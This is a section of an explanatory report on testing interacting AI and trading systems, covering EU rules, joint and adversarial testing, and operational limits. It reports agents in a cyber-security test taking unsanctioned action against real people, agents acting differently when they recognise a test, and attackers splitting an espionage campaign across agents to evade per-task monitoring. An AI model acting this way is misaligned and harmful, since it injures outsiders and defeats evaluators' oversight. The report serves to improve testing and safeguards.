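A joint test applies only to the versions tested. If one of 100 firms releases an update, its system needs new tests with the other 99. If every firm updates once a month, each at a different time, they need 100 × 99 = 9,900 pair tests a month. If they all update at the same time, each pair needs only one new test, or 4,950 a month.

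Shared release dates require half as many tests as staggered ones, but they bring back a problem from the section on fixed rules, where two firms that revised their systems at the same time kept switching between both yielding and both pressing on. Staggered releases make it easier for the systems to settle.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, already advises firms to consider retesting trading algorithms after certain changes. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists altering an algorithm's decision rules, using it in new markets, replacing a data feed and retraining a machine-learning component. The briefing also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. ESMA's announcement (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding.

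ESMA's list, which it does not present as complete, covers changes to a firm's own algorithm and to the services it depends on, but not updates to a rival's system. When two systems respond to each other, a change to either can leave them mismatched, and the firm that changed nothing may not know that its earlier test results no longer apply. Owners who agree to a joint test could also agree to announce updates and to keep running the tested version until the new one has passed.

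Systems that keep learning after deployment are harder to test, because every adjustment creates a new version. Testers can let both systems keep learning during the test, but the test must then run long enough for the failure to develop. German petrol stations took about a year to raise their margins after adopting pricing software, and simulated sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, so a week of clean results would be weak evidence in either case that the failure won't develop later.

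### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent may behave differently when it works out that it is in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, faced this question in 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents in a cyber-security test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI was unsure to what extent the agents had believed the situation was a fictional exercise.

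That doubt makes the incident hard to interpret. The agents' conduct is a much worse sign if they knew that the people they were attacking were real, because agents that believed the people were invented might have left real ones alone.

Reid and colleagues recommend what they call honeypot evaluations, in which testers run the same task several times and change only what they tell the agent, for example that this is an evaluation, that this is real use, or that nobody is monitoring. If the agent's behaviour changes, the ordinary test results are unreliable. Unchanged behaviour is less informative, because the agent may be consistent or may have ignored the statement.

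Testers also face a conflict between realism and safety. AISI's agents could reach outsiders because the test gave them access to the open internet, with some safety filters switched off. A sealed simulator would have protected outsiders, but the agents might have recognised it more easily as a simulator. Testers can address this by comparing behaviour in the simulator with records from limited real use. If an agent bargains gently in the simulator and aggressively in the field trial, the owners should believe the field trial.

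A fixed-rule system recognises a test and behaves differently during it only if somebody programs it to. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and made the company's diesel cars run more cleanly until the test ended. Inspectors can look for such a rule in the code, but nobody can reliably find the equivalent in a neural network.

### Searching for bad pairings

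Random runs seldom reach rare conditions, so testers can look for those conditions deliberately. A firm can do some of this alone. When no joint test is available, Reid and colleagues advise building a range of plausible counterparts and testing against them, although this depends heavily on guesses about how the rivals' systems work.

Bordeebook had no access to profnath's formula, but it could have found its own problem by simulating rivals that charge b times its price and trying many values of b. The price climbs whenever b is above about 0.79, which includes any rival that undercuts bordeebook by less than about 21 per cent. Most sellers who undercut do so by far less than that, so almost any sensible guess at b would have revealed the flaw.

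For more complex systems, testers can train a counterpart to find trouble. The same approach exposed a weakness in KataGo that years of ordinary play had not revealed. In a mixed-motive game, though, a search that rewards only damage will turn up counterparts that do harm even at ruinous expense to themselves, and these may not resemble any real rival. It is more useful for testers to consider only counterparts that a sensible owner might deploy, for instance because they do well against most other systems, and to search among these for ones that leave both sides worse off.

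A search for bad pairings can prove that one exists, but it cannot estimate how often one will occur, because it deliberately selects bad cases. Random runs give an estimate but miss rare cases. A testing programme needs both, and it must calculate the failure rate from the random runs alone.

### What regulators, armed forces and laboratories do now

European rules on algorithmic trading are the most developed example of compulsory testing, so it matters whether they cover interaction between rival systems. Under the European Commission's RTS 6, a firm must check, in an environment separate from live trading, that its algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. Each year it must also check that its systems can handle twice the peak number of messages and peak trading volume of the previous six months.

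The rules also require conformance testing, which checks that an algorithm connects properly to the trading venue, processes the venue's data and works with its procedure for matching orders. The test doesn't cover how the algorithm interacts with other firms' algorithms. Two programs could each pass it and still trade contracts back and forth, as the high-frequency traders' programs did in 2010.

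The companion rules for trading venues, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), come closer. A venue must offer its members either test symbols, which are dummy securities for trying out algorithms, or a realistic simulator that includes disorderly conditions. According to the rules' introduction, the tests should examine how an algorithm reacts to conditions that may create a disorderly market. Those conditions can come from a recording or a script, so the other traders in the test need not react to the algorithm. Several members could trade the same test symbol at once, but the rules don't require them to.

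Members must certify that they have tested their algorithms and explain how. They do not have to use the venue's facilities, and the venue does not have to check the results. When a venue runs a conformance test, it reports the outcome only to the member concerned. This protects trade secrets, but it also means nobody has to examine how two members' algorithms behave together. The rules require sensible tests of single algorithms and leave controls during trading to handle most of the interaction between them.

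Even this much testing would be hard to arrange between armed forces. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of war by accident. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating close to each other. A similar agreement could set rules of conduct for autonomous vehicles and weapons. Other proposals include marking autonomous systems so the other side can recognise them, keeping them out of certain areas, and publishing how a country tests its weapons.

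Under these measures, countries share conventions and test methods but keep their software secret. Agreed conduct could prevent some misadjustments, just as two drivers can avoid a collision by keeping to the right without knowing how the other's car works, but it could not reveal an unexpected loop between two particular weapons. Each country could test its own weapon against many simulated opponents that follow the agreed rules and against some that break them.

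AI companies test interaction even less systematically. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, concludes that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. In the safety documents that developers publish with their models, he found only one multi-agent evaluation, the contest between vending-machine businesses, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. He also argues that agents that are safe individually are often not safe as a group. In 2025, for example, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, and monitoring each task separately failed to stop it. That attack was deliberate, but it shows how checks on single agents can miss what a group is doing.

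Reid and colleagues propose making joint testing a condition of taking part in a shared market or platform. They distinguish three settings by who has authority over the agents. A single organisation can test all its agents together. Where several organisations operate under common rules, no participant can examine the whole system, so the rules should require everyone to take part in joint exercises and provide a place to hold them. On the open internet, where there is no common authority, an organisation can either restrict what its agent may do and test it against hostile strangers, or adopt voluntary standards and have its agent deal only with others it has verified as meeting them. The second option needs shared infrastructure, such as identity registers, that is not yet widely established.

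Compulsory testing looks most practical in the middle setting, because an exchange or online marketplace can refuse entry to a firm that will not take part. But these operators have their own commercial interests. A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may not be eager to find out that its sellers' programs keep prices high. Reid and colleagues also list the testing method itself as an open problem, because there is no standard way yet to run agents from many owners together over long periods.

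### Which failures need limits in operation

Joint tests are best at finding failures that occur whenever two particular systems interact, and are much less useful for finding those that require many systems, a long time or an unusual event.

| Failure | Would a joint test find it? | Protection in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible conventions | Usually, within a few encounters | Notice of updates and new tests |
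| Feedback loop between two systems | Usually, if both can respond at full scale | Limits on prices, volumes or repeated actions |
| Retaliation after an error | If testers inject errors | A cap on automatic retaliation |
| Many systems acting alike | Only with realistic numbers of them | Rate limits and monitoring of the whole market |
| Drift in systems that keep learning | Only as far as the test runs | Regular retesting and alerts for changed behaviour |
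| Rare outside events | Seldom | Halts and human review |

A great advantage of limits is that an owner can impose them without knowing anything about the rival. In the earlier example of two weapons that answer every shot with two, the tenth reply is 1,024 shots. If each system must wait for a person after two automatic replies, the exchange stops after the fourth reply, which is 16 shots. If only one side adopts this limit, the exchange stops after the fifth reply at the latest, which is 32 shots. That side takes a risk if the attack turns out to be real, but it doesn't need an agreement, a shared simulator or access to the enemy's software.

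RTS 6 requires a similar safeguard for trading. After a set number of repeated executions, a strategy must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Firms must also block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. ESMA reports that supervisors reviewed such controls in 2024, following a flash crash in the Nordic markets two years earlier. Most firms had them, but their practices often differed and were not always robust.

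Monitoring has to be fast enough to help. The same rules require an alert within five seconds of signs of trouble. In the flash crash of 2010, programs passed 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds, so an alert after five seconds would have left a person nine seconds to understand what was happening and act. Human monitoring suits slower failures, such as the booksellers' spiral, which took weeks. For the fastest failures, the limit has to act automatically, as a circuit breaker does.

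No single participant can see what the whole market is doing, so Reid and colleagues want the market operator to watch for many agents making the same move at once. The operator could then slow or pause transactions. They advise keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents cannot plan around them. European trading venues may already withhold the numerical settings of their volatility controls.

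Limits that protect each firm individually can be badly matched. If every firm's program withdraws from the market at the same warning sign, no buyers remain. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down its algorithm without causing disorder, but a firm that tests this alone has to assume that other traders will stay in the market. Firms that test together don't need that assumption, because they can trigger all their limits at once and see who is left to trade.
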